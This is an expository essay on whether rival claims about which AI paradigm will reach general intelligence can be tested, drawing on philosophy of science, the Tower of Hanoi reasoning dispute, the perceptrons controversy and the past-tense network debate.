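# Can disputes over which AI paradigm will reach general intelligence be tested?

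## What the rival claims say and what a test needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine ability at or above the human level across most cognitive tasks. AI researchers disagree about which approach will produce it. The dominant approach is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers first train to predict text, then usually train further and connect to software tools. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are LLMs. Some researchers expect larger and better LLMs to reach AGI. Others expect LLMs to fall short at any size, and want a different kind of system or one that combines LLMs with other methods.

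Both camps often cite the same test results, which raises the question of whether any result could settle their dispute over paradigms. A paradigm is a broad approach to building AI. It includes the system's architecture, what engineers train it to do, the data they train it on, and how they expect it to improve.

Several positions have defenders in 2026. The scaling position is that LLMs will reach general intelligence through more computing power, more data and step-by-step improvements in training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that a machine needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, and that training on text will not produce an adequate one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wants machines that learn continually from the results of their own actions rather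 than from human writing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no computer model will reach general intelligence, because doing so is mathematically impossible.

### What counts as "an LLM"

An LLM is harder to define than it sounds. In a typical system of 2026, the architecture (the computational structure) is a transformer, which computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) how much weight to give every earlier token. Engineers first train the model with the objective of predicting the next token, using an enormous body of text as data. A second round of training changes both the objective and the data. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning strengthens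 whatever led to correct answers. Engineers then wrap the model in a harness, the software that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. One of those tools usually runs code that the model writes.

The claim that LLMs cannot reason may refer to the text predictor, the model after reinforcement learning, or the whole system, and test results depend on which one is meant. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share a backbone, though R1 had extra reinforcement learning. V3 did as well or better on easy puzzles with fewer tokens, but R1 did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. The models had the same architecture, so the difference came from training.

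Tools make a larger difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuit problems of increasing depth. The models' accuracy collapsed on deep problems without tools, but their success rate per step stayed much steadier when they had a tool that executed their code. Tools also help other architectures. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave tools to recurrent networks and to Mamba, alternatives to the transformer that carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. With a search tool, these models solved problems on graphs of 1,000 nodes, much larger than the graphs they were trained on.

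A critic could be right about the bare transformer and a defender right about the transformer with tools, even if they agree on all the facts. When a model writes a program and a tool runs it, it is also unclear which paradigm should get the credit. Running a program step by step is symbolic computation, which neurosymbolic researchers recommend. A defender of LLMs can answer that the model wrote the program, and that a person who does long division on paper is still the one dividing. Both sides can therefore claim the success of a hybrid system, which combines parts from rival paradigms.

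### Sufficiency, insufficiency and priority

A sufficiency claim is the claim that a named paradigm, scaled up and improved step by step, will reach general intelligence. An insufficiency claim is the claim that the paradigm will not do so at any scale. A priority claim is the claim that it will do so before any other paradigm.

The claim "LLMs will reach AGI" sets no date. One qualifying system would confirm it, but no observation could refute it, because after any number of failures a defender can point to next year's models, or to models a hundred times larger. One qualifying system would refute the negation, "LLMs will never reach AGI", but no number of failures would confirm it. Both claims cover an unlimited future and an unlimited range of model sizes, and researchers can observe only a finite part of each.

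Adding a date changes this, because "An LLM will reach AGI by 31 December 2030" is either true or false on 1 January 2031, provided that everyone accepts the same definitions. If an LLM reaches AGI by then, the undated claim that LLMs are sufficient is also true. If none does, the dated claim is false, but the undated one could still be true, since its defenders may only have been wrong about speed. Critics of a paradigm can therefore win every dated bet for decades without proving that it will never work.

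A priority claim, that one paradigm will reach AGI before its rivals, stays open until some system reaches AGI. That first system then confirms or refutes the claim, even if the claim gave no date. Two rival priority claims cannot both be true, but two sufficiency claims can, since LLMs might reach AGI in one decade and a system built on world models in the next. A true priority claim implies the sufficiency claim for the same paradigm, but a false one does not refute it, because the paradigm could come second. "LLMs are the wrong path" can mean that LLMs will never reach AGI, or only that something else will reach it sooner, which is a much weaker claim. The failure of LLMs would not be evidence that a rival would succeed.

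Observation cannot confirm a claim that a paradigm is insufficient if the claim has no date, but a proof could, and Landgrebe and Smith offer an argument of that kind. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that the average along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They illustrate the term with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round, since the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is roughly 0.949. They argue that machine learning generalises reliably only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and that new data from a non-ergodic process do not. They conclude that no sample of human behaviour could ever be adequate.

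The last step is the weak one. Good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in new situations for any learner, people included, but that does not prove the learner will fail. Landgrebe and Smith also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence against their claim. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which found material flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Part of that evidence weakens their case, because tests that reject correct programs make scores too low. The audit also found signs that models had seen solutions during training, which would make scores too high. This second finding supports their objection, but anyone who wants to test the impossibility claim still needs to know which performance, on which test, its defenders would accept as a refutation.

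### Why a failed prediction rarely refutes a paradigm

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, they need auxiliary assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

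*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard illustration, from astronomy. Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. The mechanics also predicted the wrong orbit for Mercury, so they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time the mechanics was wrong, and Einstein later explained the orbit. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone whether the mechanics or the assumption about the planets was at fault. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough others.

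The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos tried to work out when this sort of defence is respectable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. A programme has a hard core that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. It is progressive if the revisions predict new facts that no rival would lead us to expect and some of those predictions come true. His example is Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated it would using Newton's theory. A programme is degenerating if its revisions predict nothing new and only explain failures after the event, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover,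 so his criterion describes how a programme is doing at a given time and is not a final verdict.

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, think that Lakatos's scheme mostly fits AI. Researchers committed to deep learning respond to failure by adjusting the model's settings or blaming a shortage of data or computing power, much as the Newtonians looked for another planet. Dotan and Milli caution that a type of model is not itself a theory and does not consist of hypotheses. The scheme fits more closely where networks serve as theories of the brain, a field to which *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies it. In AI, the nearest thing to a hard core is probably the sufficiency claim.

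### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, for example, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Reasoning models are LLMs that write out long chains of intermediate thought before they answer. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. The team took 25 samples per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models.

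Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly with five disks, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, and accuracy fell to near zero. Near the point of collapse, they began to use fewer tokens for thinking, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

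In Duhem's terms, the prediction rested on several assumptions. If these models can reason generally, every puzzle has a solution, the models have room to write it down, and a complete list of moves is a good measure of reasoning, then the models will solve the large puzzles. They did not, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, challenged the auxiliary assumptions. One of its objections is correct. The Apple team included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a separate re-examination, confirms that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the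 solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection about room to write is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that the models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid excessive length. That may be true of some cases, but Lakatos distrusted this kind of repair, because the original explanation predicted the collapse at the wrong number of disks and the replacement would fit a collapse at any number.

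*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) contains a better defence, which is that models make small random errors that accumulate. This can look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time, independently, completes 31 moves in 73 percent of attempts, 255 moves in 8 percent, and the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle in about 0.003 percent. The paper's error model predicts a particular accuracy curve, which fits results from a variant of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks and from an unrelated problem about choosing numbers from a list, where the prompt already contained the method. The curve could have failed to fit either problem, so this defence is closer to what Lakatos asked for. However, random errors alone do not explain why the models cut back on thinking as the puzzles got harder.

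Neither side has to give up its core claim. A critic can accept the error curve and reply that unreliable execution is the defect explicit symbols would fix.

### How much a result should count

A result that refutes nobody can still favour one side. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation *E* is if one view, *H*₁, is true than if its rival, *H*₂, is true:

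$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless for choosing between the views. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the observation should shift the odds.

Suppose a critic of LLMs gives the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi a probability of 0.9, and a defender who expects small errors to accumulate gives it 0.8. The ratio is about 1.1, so the collapse is barely evidence for the critic's view. If the defender had instead promised near-perfect execution and given the collapse a probability of only 0.1, the ratio would be 9, and the same result would be much stronger evidence. The weight of the result therefore depends on what the defender was committed to before the experiment. Auxiliary assumptions added afterwards weaken the test because they let people raise the probability of a result they have already seen.

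### When the definition decides the dispute

The definitions of AGI collected in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cast doubt on an assumption made so far, that people would recognise AGI when it arrived. OpenAI's charter refers to autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google's definition requires only that a system be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents reportedly show that the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Under such a rule, a change in prices could bring that declaration closer even if no model had changed.

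Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, put the problem to a direct trial. The subject was a stylised claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorted prominent definitions by what they count as an achievement and applied each group to that claim:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
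|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | Open, for lack of evidence on labour substitution |
| Level on a scale of performance and breadth | Not there yet; "Emerging", below the "Competent" level |
| Full profile of human mental abilities | Fails, notably on long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails; the best 2025 competition entry solved 24 percent of a private set of new puzzles |
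| Nothing, because no single definition is possible | No verdict |

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may well change some of these rows. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, with no independent check. But the argument needs only two rows to differ. A defender of LLMs who counts task performance and a critic who counts learning efficiency could place opposite bets on the same system and both win. Aguilera Briones therefore requires a definition that a system could fail, with a threshold fixed before anyone sees the results.

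Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, starts from a different idea of general intelligence, taken from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this correlation "general intelligence". Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, against 40 to 60 percent in typical human studies. In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, models became less general in this sense as they became more capable. The common factor's share fell from 92 percent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent once specialised reasoning models arrived.

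The 64 percent comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats the change as provisional. Part of the common factor also arises because early models were bad at everything and late ones were good at everything. A correlation across models is also hard to use in a dispute between paradigms, because it describes a group and cannot show that any one system has reached general intelligence.

### Four requirements of a fair test

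A fair test needs a date, a measurable outcome, a rule for hybrid systems, and agreement beforehand on what each side predicts.

The date should come with a named judge, so that nobody can extend the deadline when it passes. The outcome should be defined as a score on particular tasks instead of as "AGI", with a threshold, a human comparison group and a permitted harness, and someone should check that the tasks have solutions. The choice of measure is part of the dispute. Dotan and Milli argue that as deep learning rose, researchers shifted towards evaluation with abundant data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Both sides therefore have to agree on the measure before they see any results.

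For hybrids, the parties can list the components that count as part of the paradigm, or they can agree to test systems with components removed or replaced. They could run a model with and without its code tool, as in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, or keep the tool and replace the transformer, in the spirit of *To Infinity and Beyond*. The results would give little support to pure neural networks if performance disappeared without the tool, and would show that the transformer was not essential if performance survived its replacement.

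To agree beforehand, each side writes down how probable it considers each outcome and which auxiliary assumptions it accepts. If their probabilities are nearly the same, the test cannot separate the two views, and it is better to learn that before running it. If the Apple team and its critics had done this, they would have had to decide in advance whether a model passes when it writes a correct program for 15 disks but then fails to work out the moves for eight disks itself.

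## Perceptrons and the first rejection of neural networks, 1958–1988

AI researchers were already arguing over paradigms in the late 1950s. Some built neural networks, machines that learn from examples by changing the strength of the connections between many simple units. Others wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, an approach known as symbolic AI. By the early 1970s most of the field had given up on neural networks, and many people believed that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had proved them a dead end. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but that belief turned out to be wrong, since LLMs are neural networks.

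### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published his design for the perceptron in 1958. The first machine, the Mark 1, filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, mostly placed at random, connected the sensors to 512 association units, each of which fired if it received enough signal from its few sensors. Adjustable connections ran from the association units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Small electric motors turned the dials that stored the strengths, or weights, of these connections.

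A response unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by its weight, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If *vᵢ* is 1 when association unit *i* fires and 0 when it does not, *wᵢ* is the weight and θ is the threshold, then the output *o* is

$$o = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i v_i \geq \theta, \qquad o = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

To train the machine, an operator shows it a pattern, compares the output with the correct answer *t*, and changes each weight by

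$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,v_i$$

where η is a small positive number. If the answer was right, nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and did not, the weights from the active association units go up, and if it fired wrongly they go down. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every pattern correctly, this procedure will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem is no help when no such setting exists.

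The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron project, announced it to the press in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and had it judge whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field of view. It was right 97 times out of 100. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) says the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He afterwards complained about the press coverage, though he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

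The demonstration was much easier than it looked. A perceptron of this kind groups patterns by how much they overlap on the retina. A square on the left and a square on the right activate different sensors, so the machine could tell them apart, but it had no way to recognise that both were squares. Rosenblatt said this in his papers, starting in 1958.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

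Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single threshold unit, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ, could compute it. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ |

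Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, this sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

One extra unit, called a hidden unit because it sits between the inputs and the output, is enough to fix this. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. It therefore fires when only one input is 1, but when both are 1 it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire.

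All of this was already known by 1969. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that loop-free networks of threshold units can compute any logical function (Liu, 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*). In a 1961 review of the field, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and recommended adding more layers. Hawkins also noted the obstacle that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate layers.

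### The theorems of 1969

Rosenblatt's machine had association units between its inputs and its output, and one association unit wired to both inputs could help it compute exclusive-or. To show a limit on the perceptron, Minsky and Papert therefore had to do more than prove that a single unit connected directly to the inputs cannot compute exclusive-or. They spent several years on a stronger result before publishing *Perceptrons* in 1969.

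Minsky and Papert studied machines with two stages. In the first, each association unit computes some function of part of the retina. In the second, one threshold unit adds up the results with adjustable weights. The important restriction is that each association unit may receive input from only a limited number of points, or only from points inside a circle of limited diameter. Without such a restriction there would be nothing to prove, since a single association unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself.

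Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of active points is odd or even, on a retina of *n* points only if at least one of its association units depends on all *n*. The proof uses symmetry. Suppose a perceptron computes parity and each of its association units depends on at most *k* points. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so the perceptron still works after shuffling the points of the retina, and also after averaging its weighted sums over every possible shuffle. The averaged sum depends only on the number of active points, *m*, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must be below the threshold at *m* = 0, reach it at *m* = 1, fall below it again at *m* = 2, and so on up to *n*. A polynomial that changes sides *n* times has degree at least *n*, so *k* cannot be smaller than *n*.

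Another theorem concerns connectedness, or whether the active points form one piece. To detect connectedness, at least one association unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, that number is already many hundreds.

The proof is short for machines whose association units each take input from only a small circle of the image. It uses a long figure in separate pieces, with two ends that can each be redrawn. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in pieces again. If the figure is longer than the circles are wide, no association unit takes input from both ends, so redrawing one end changes the weighted sum by the same amount whether or not the other has been redrawn. To classify the joined figures correctly, the machine needs each change on its own to lift the sum over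 the threshold. Both changes together then lift it further still, so the machine wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert also pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. To test connectedness, it can find an active point, erase it along with everything attached to it, and check whether anything is left.

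The theorems hold whether the association units get their functions from random wiring or from training, but they don't apply to machines with more stages. For example, a chain of small exclusive-or networks, each passing its running result to the next, can compute the parity of any number of points with no unit receiving more than three signals.

The book contains very little about machines with more layers, and no theorem about them. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines.

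### How the dispute closed

By the time the book came out, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had already stopped. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford developed its own learning rule for single-layer networks in 1960, then spent years looking for one that worked on several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas and signal filters, where his single-layer rule worked very well. Engineers later built it into modems.

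The group at the Stanford Research Institute faced the same problem when its money was running out. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build a robot called Shakey. The book cannot have caused either departure, but its arguments may have contributed, because Minsky had been making some of them in print and at conferences since around 1960.

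That left Rosenblatt, who was short of money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's money went to symbolic AI. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969 because he did not promise applications. A colleague at Cornell University recalled instead that Rosenblatt received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until Congress restricted the military's research spending in its budget for 1970. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

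Competition for funds was also part of the reason Minsky and Papert wrote the book. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research and said they had thought work on neural networks was wasting money and effort.

The main reply from Rosenblatt's side was a 1970 review by his colleague David Block, who argued that people are bad at judging parity and connectedness too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and a machine meant to model human perception need not do better. This is a fair point about psychology, but it did little to help anyone who wanted a useful machine. Block's stronger argument was that perceptron researchers had never regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step, while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure.

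Geoffrey Hinton, who began graduate work on neural networks in Edinburgh in 1972, recalled in the *Communications of the ACM* article *Neural Net Worth* that *Perceptrons* had left people thinking such machines were nonsense. "It didn't actually say that, but that's how the community interpreted the book," he said. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. This was weak evidence, because neural networks, the main competitor, had lost most of their researchers and funding.

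Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the theorems came to be read as a verdict on all neural networks because of symbolic AI's rise. Symbolic AI had gained institutions, authority and control over resources, and the claim that its rival had been refuted helped to justify this. Among the researchers themselves, what the results meant had been much less settled. Nils Nilsson, who was in the Stanford Research Institute group, told *Discover* that the book dealt with a special category of perceptrons, and that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could train more than one layer.

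Olazaran's method weakens his account. His thesis assumes that the winner's technical superiority cannot explain why a controversy ended, because superiority is what the controversy decides. This rules out Nilsson's explanation in advance, yet the interviews in the thesis support it quite well. Widrow and others say they left because they were stuck on a technical problem and something else was working. The interviews date from around 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion, which may have affected what people remembered.

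Minsky's and Papert's own accounts shifted. In 1981 Minsky said that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them. By 1988 Papert was saying that the field had appropriated their work as proof that neural networks were universally bad, and that more than half of the book reported findings in the perceptron's favour. He also described the standard history as a romantic story in which he is given a role (Papert, 1988). Both explanations are probably partly right. The failure to train networks with several layers explains why researchers left in the 1960s, and the common reading of the book helps explain why so few replaced them in the 1970s.

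### Backpropagation and the reply of 1988

Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output of every unit it trains. The operator supplies this for response units, but nobody knows the correct output of a hidden unit, so the rule could not be extended to deeper layers.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a method that gets around this. Paul Werbos had found it in 1974 and David Parker in 1985, according to the University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research*, but the 1986 work brought it to wide attention.

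The method replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, such as σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so there is no way to tell whether the change was in the right direction. The smooth curve gives every weight a small, measurable effect on the error, and backpropagation calculates all these effects together.

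Consider a network with one output unit. The network first runs forwards and produces hidden outputs *hⱼ* and a final output *o*. If the error is ½(*t* − *o*)², the correction signal for the output unit is

$$\delta = (t - o)\,o(1 - o)$$

This is Rosenblatt's difference between the correct and actual output, multiplied by the slope of the curve. The network then sends this signal backwards through the connections. Hidden unit *j*, which is connected to the output by weight *wⱼ*, receives

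$$\delta_j = h_j(1 - h_j)\,w_j\,\delta$$

A hidden unit therefore gets a large share of the correction if it has a strong connection to the output, and the sign of that share depends on whether the connection pushed the output up or down. Each weight then changes by η times the correction signal of the unit it leads into, times the output of the unit it comes from. With more layers, the same step repeats for each layer, and one backward pass computes the correction for every weight.

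Small networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and parity, which contradicted the impression that hidden layers could not be trained. The parity result was consistent with the 1969 theorem, because the networks' hidden units were connected to every input.

Minsky and Papert responded in 1988 with an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, in which they stood by their theorems. They argued that backpropagation was an efficient way to do hill-climbing, an old method in which a machine keeps making small changes that improve its performance. A hill-climber can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. They also objected that backpropagation had so far succeeded only on very small problems, which gave little indication of how it would do on large ones.

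These objections were reasonable in 1988, and unlike the remark about sterility, they could be tested. Backpropagation does lack the guarantee that Rosenblatt had for one layer, but the prediction about size was wrong. Yann LeCun told Communications of the ACM that networks rarely got stuck in bad solutions if they were larger than the problem required, and that they kept working better as they grew. In his view, people were convinced by experimental results, not theorems. Convincing them took a long time, and neural networks went through a second decline first.

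### What the proofs could show

Minsky and Papert proved that machines of a certain class cannot compute parity or connectedness. The argument against neural networks in the 1970s depended on this result and on the unproved premise that neural networks would always belong to that class. Most people who built neural networks already rejected that premise. They knew that networks with hidden units could compute these functions, and they were trying to train such networks.

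The theorems themselves should have changed opinion very little. Rosenblatt had listed connectedness among his hardest unsolved problems in 1962, so supporters of neural networks had as much reason as opponents to expect the single-layer machine to fail at it. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The failure of several good groups to train a second layer was better evidence for the opponents, because it was more likely if no practical method existed. But one would also expect a few years of failure if a method existed and was hard to find.

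Any modern proof that LLMs cannot do something raises the same question about its second premise, since developers can add whatever the theorem leaves out. Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim would still apply after such additions, because it covers every computer model, but they must then show that their mathematical conditions hold for all of them.

Minsky and Papert's judgement that multilayer machines would prove sterile was harder to settle than their theorems. In 1969 they had suggested that someone might find either a powerful convergence theorem or a profound reason why there could not be one. By 1988 neither had appeared. Researchers had a training method that often worked, but with no general guarantee that it would, and Minsky and Papert had never specified whether multilayer machines would count as sterile in that case.

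## Rules against networks in language learning, 1986 to now

In 1986, the year he helped publish backpropagation, David Rumelhart used Rosenblatt's older learning rule to challenge a central idea of linguistics. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a single-layer network that learned to turn English verbs into the past tense. Linguists generally assumed that people do this by applying rules stored in the mind, but the network had no rules. The dispute that followed produced much more precise predictions than the one over perceptrons, but forty years later the two sides still do not agree on who won.

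### A network with no rules in it

Psychologists cared about the past tense because of a mistake children make. A small child first uses a few common verbs correctly, most of them irregular, such as *came* and *went*. The child later starts to say *comed* or *camed*, and produces *ricked* from *rick*, a verb an experimenter made up. The child has probably never heard these forms, so many researchers took them as evidence of a newly learned rule. The correct irregular forms return over several years.

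Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to produce the same sequence without a rule. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms because balls of wax press against one another, although nothing in the process contains a description of that pattern.

A network has a fixed number of input units, but verbs vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each verb into overlapping triples of sounds. *Came* gives three triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. The 35 sounds can form 42,875 triples, and a unit for each would have required far too many connections. They therefore described each triple by features of its sounds, such as whether the middle one is a vowel. This left 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 adjustable weights.

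Each output unit summed its weighted inputs, as a perceptron does, but fired with probability σ((net − θ)/*T*) rather than whenever the sum passed the threshold θ. σ is the same smooth curve as in backpropagation, net is the weighted sum, and *T* sets how random the unit is. The randomness slowed learning, so the regular verbs interfered with the irregular ones for longer.

A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Each input switches on one unit from {1, 2, 3}, one from {4, 5, 6} and one from {7, 8}. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 for 8, or 8 for 7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays unchanged. After training on the exception and one regular pattern, the network got each output unit right close to 90 percent of the time. It then trained on all 18 possible patterns. The 17 regular ones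 shifted the weights towards swapping, and the network began to get the exception wrong. It relearned the exception only once it had nearly mastered the regular patterns, because the learning rule changes weights only after errors and the regular patterns by then caused almost none.

The full network behaved in the same way. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, most of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. By the end the network made almost no errors on these verbs. But for about 20 rounds after they added the new verbs, forms such as *gived* were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs.

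This dip came largely from the training schedule. Irregular verbs made up 80 percent of the list in round 10 and 20 percent in round 11. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that this exaggerated the change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies also grow explosively at some point. They also made untested predictions, for example that speakers would sometimes add the ending twice, as in *dripted*, especially with verbs ending in *p* or *k*.

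### The same 72 verbs, counted twice

To find out whether the network had learned anything general, Rumelhart and McClelland gave it 86 rarer verbs it had never met, 72 of them regular. It could answer with any string of sounds, and an answer counted if its strength reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regular verbs came out as follows:

| Answers above the threshold | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
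| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the network's answers included the correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs it answered, or 91 percent. Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, counted as successes only the 48 verbs for which the network gave the correct form and no other, which gives a failure rate of 33 percent. Both calculations are right, but they depend on whether a network passes if it offers both *kidded* and *kid*, and whether having no answer for *jump* is a failure. Nobody had agreed on these criteria before the test.

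The network made some bizarre errors, turning *mail* into *membled*, *tour* into *toureder* and *squat* into *squakt*. Rumelhart and McClelland defended it by noting that children make mistakes too, and that in a classic experiment children gave the regular form for only 51 percent of invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments make children look less capable than they are, and that children grow into adults, who never say *membled*. The point about adults is hard to answer, because when the network made these errors it had already been trained on each of its 336 regular verbs at least 190 times.

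Pinker and Prince also objected to the network's design. Its code could not represent certain words, because it recorded which triples a word contained but not their order or number. If letters stand for sounds, *banana* and *bananana* contain the same triples. The network received only the sound of a verb, so it could not tell apart verbs that sound the same but have different past tenses, as when someone *rang* a bell but an army *ringed* a city. It could just as easily learn rules unlike those of any human language, such as adding *t* to every word that begins with *b*.

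Their most important objection was that the network could not represent "any verb, whatever it sounds like". Everything it learned was tied to particular sounds, so it could fail on an ordinary verb whose sounds did not overlap enough with those in training.

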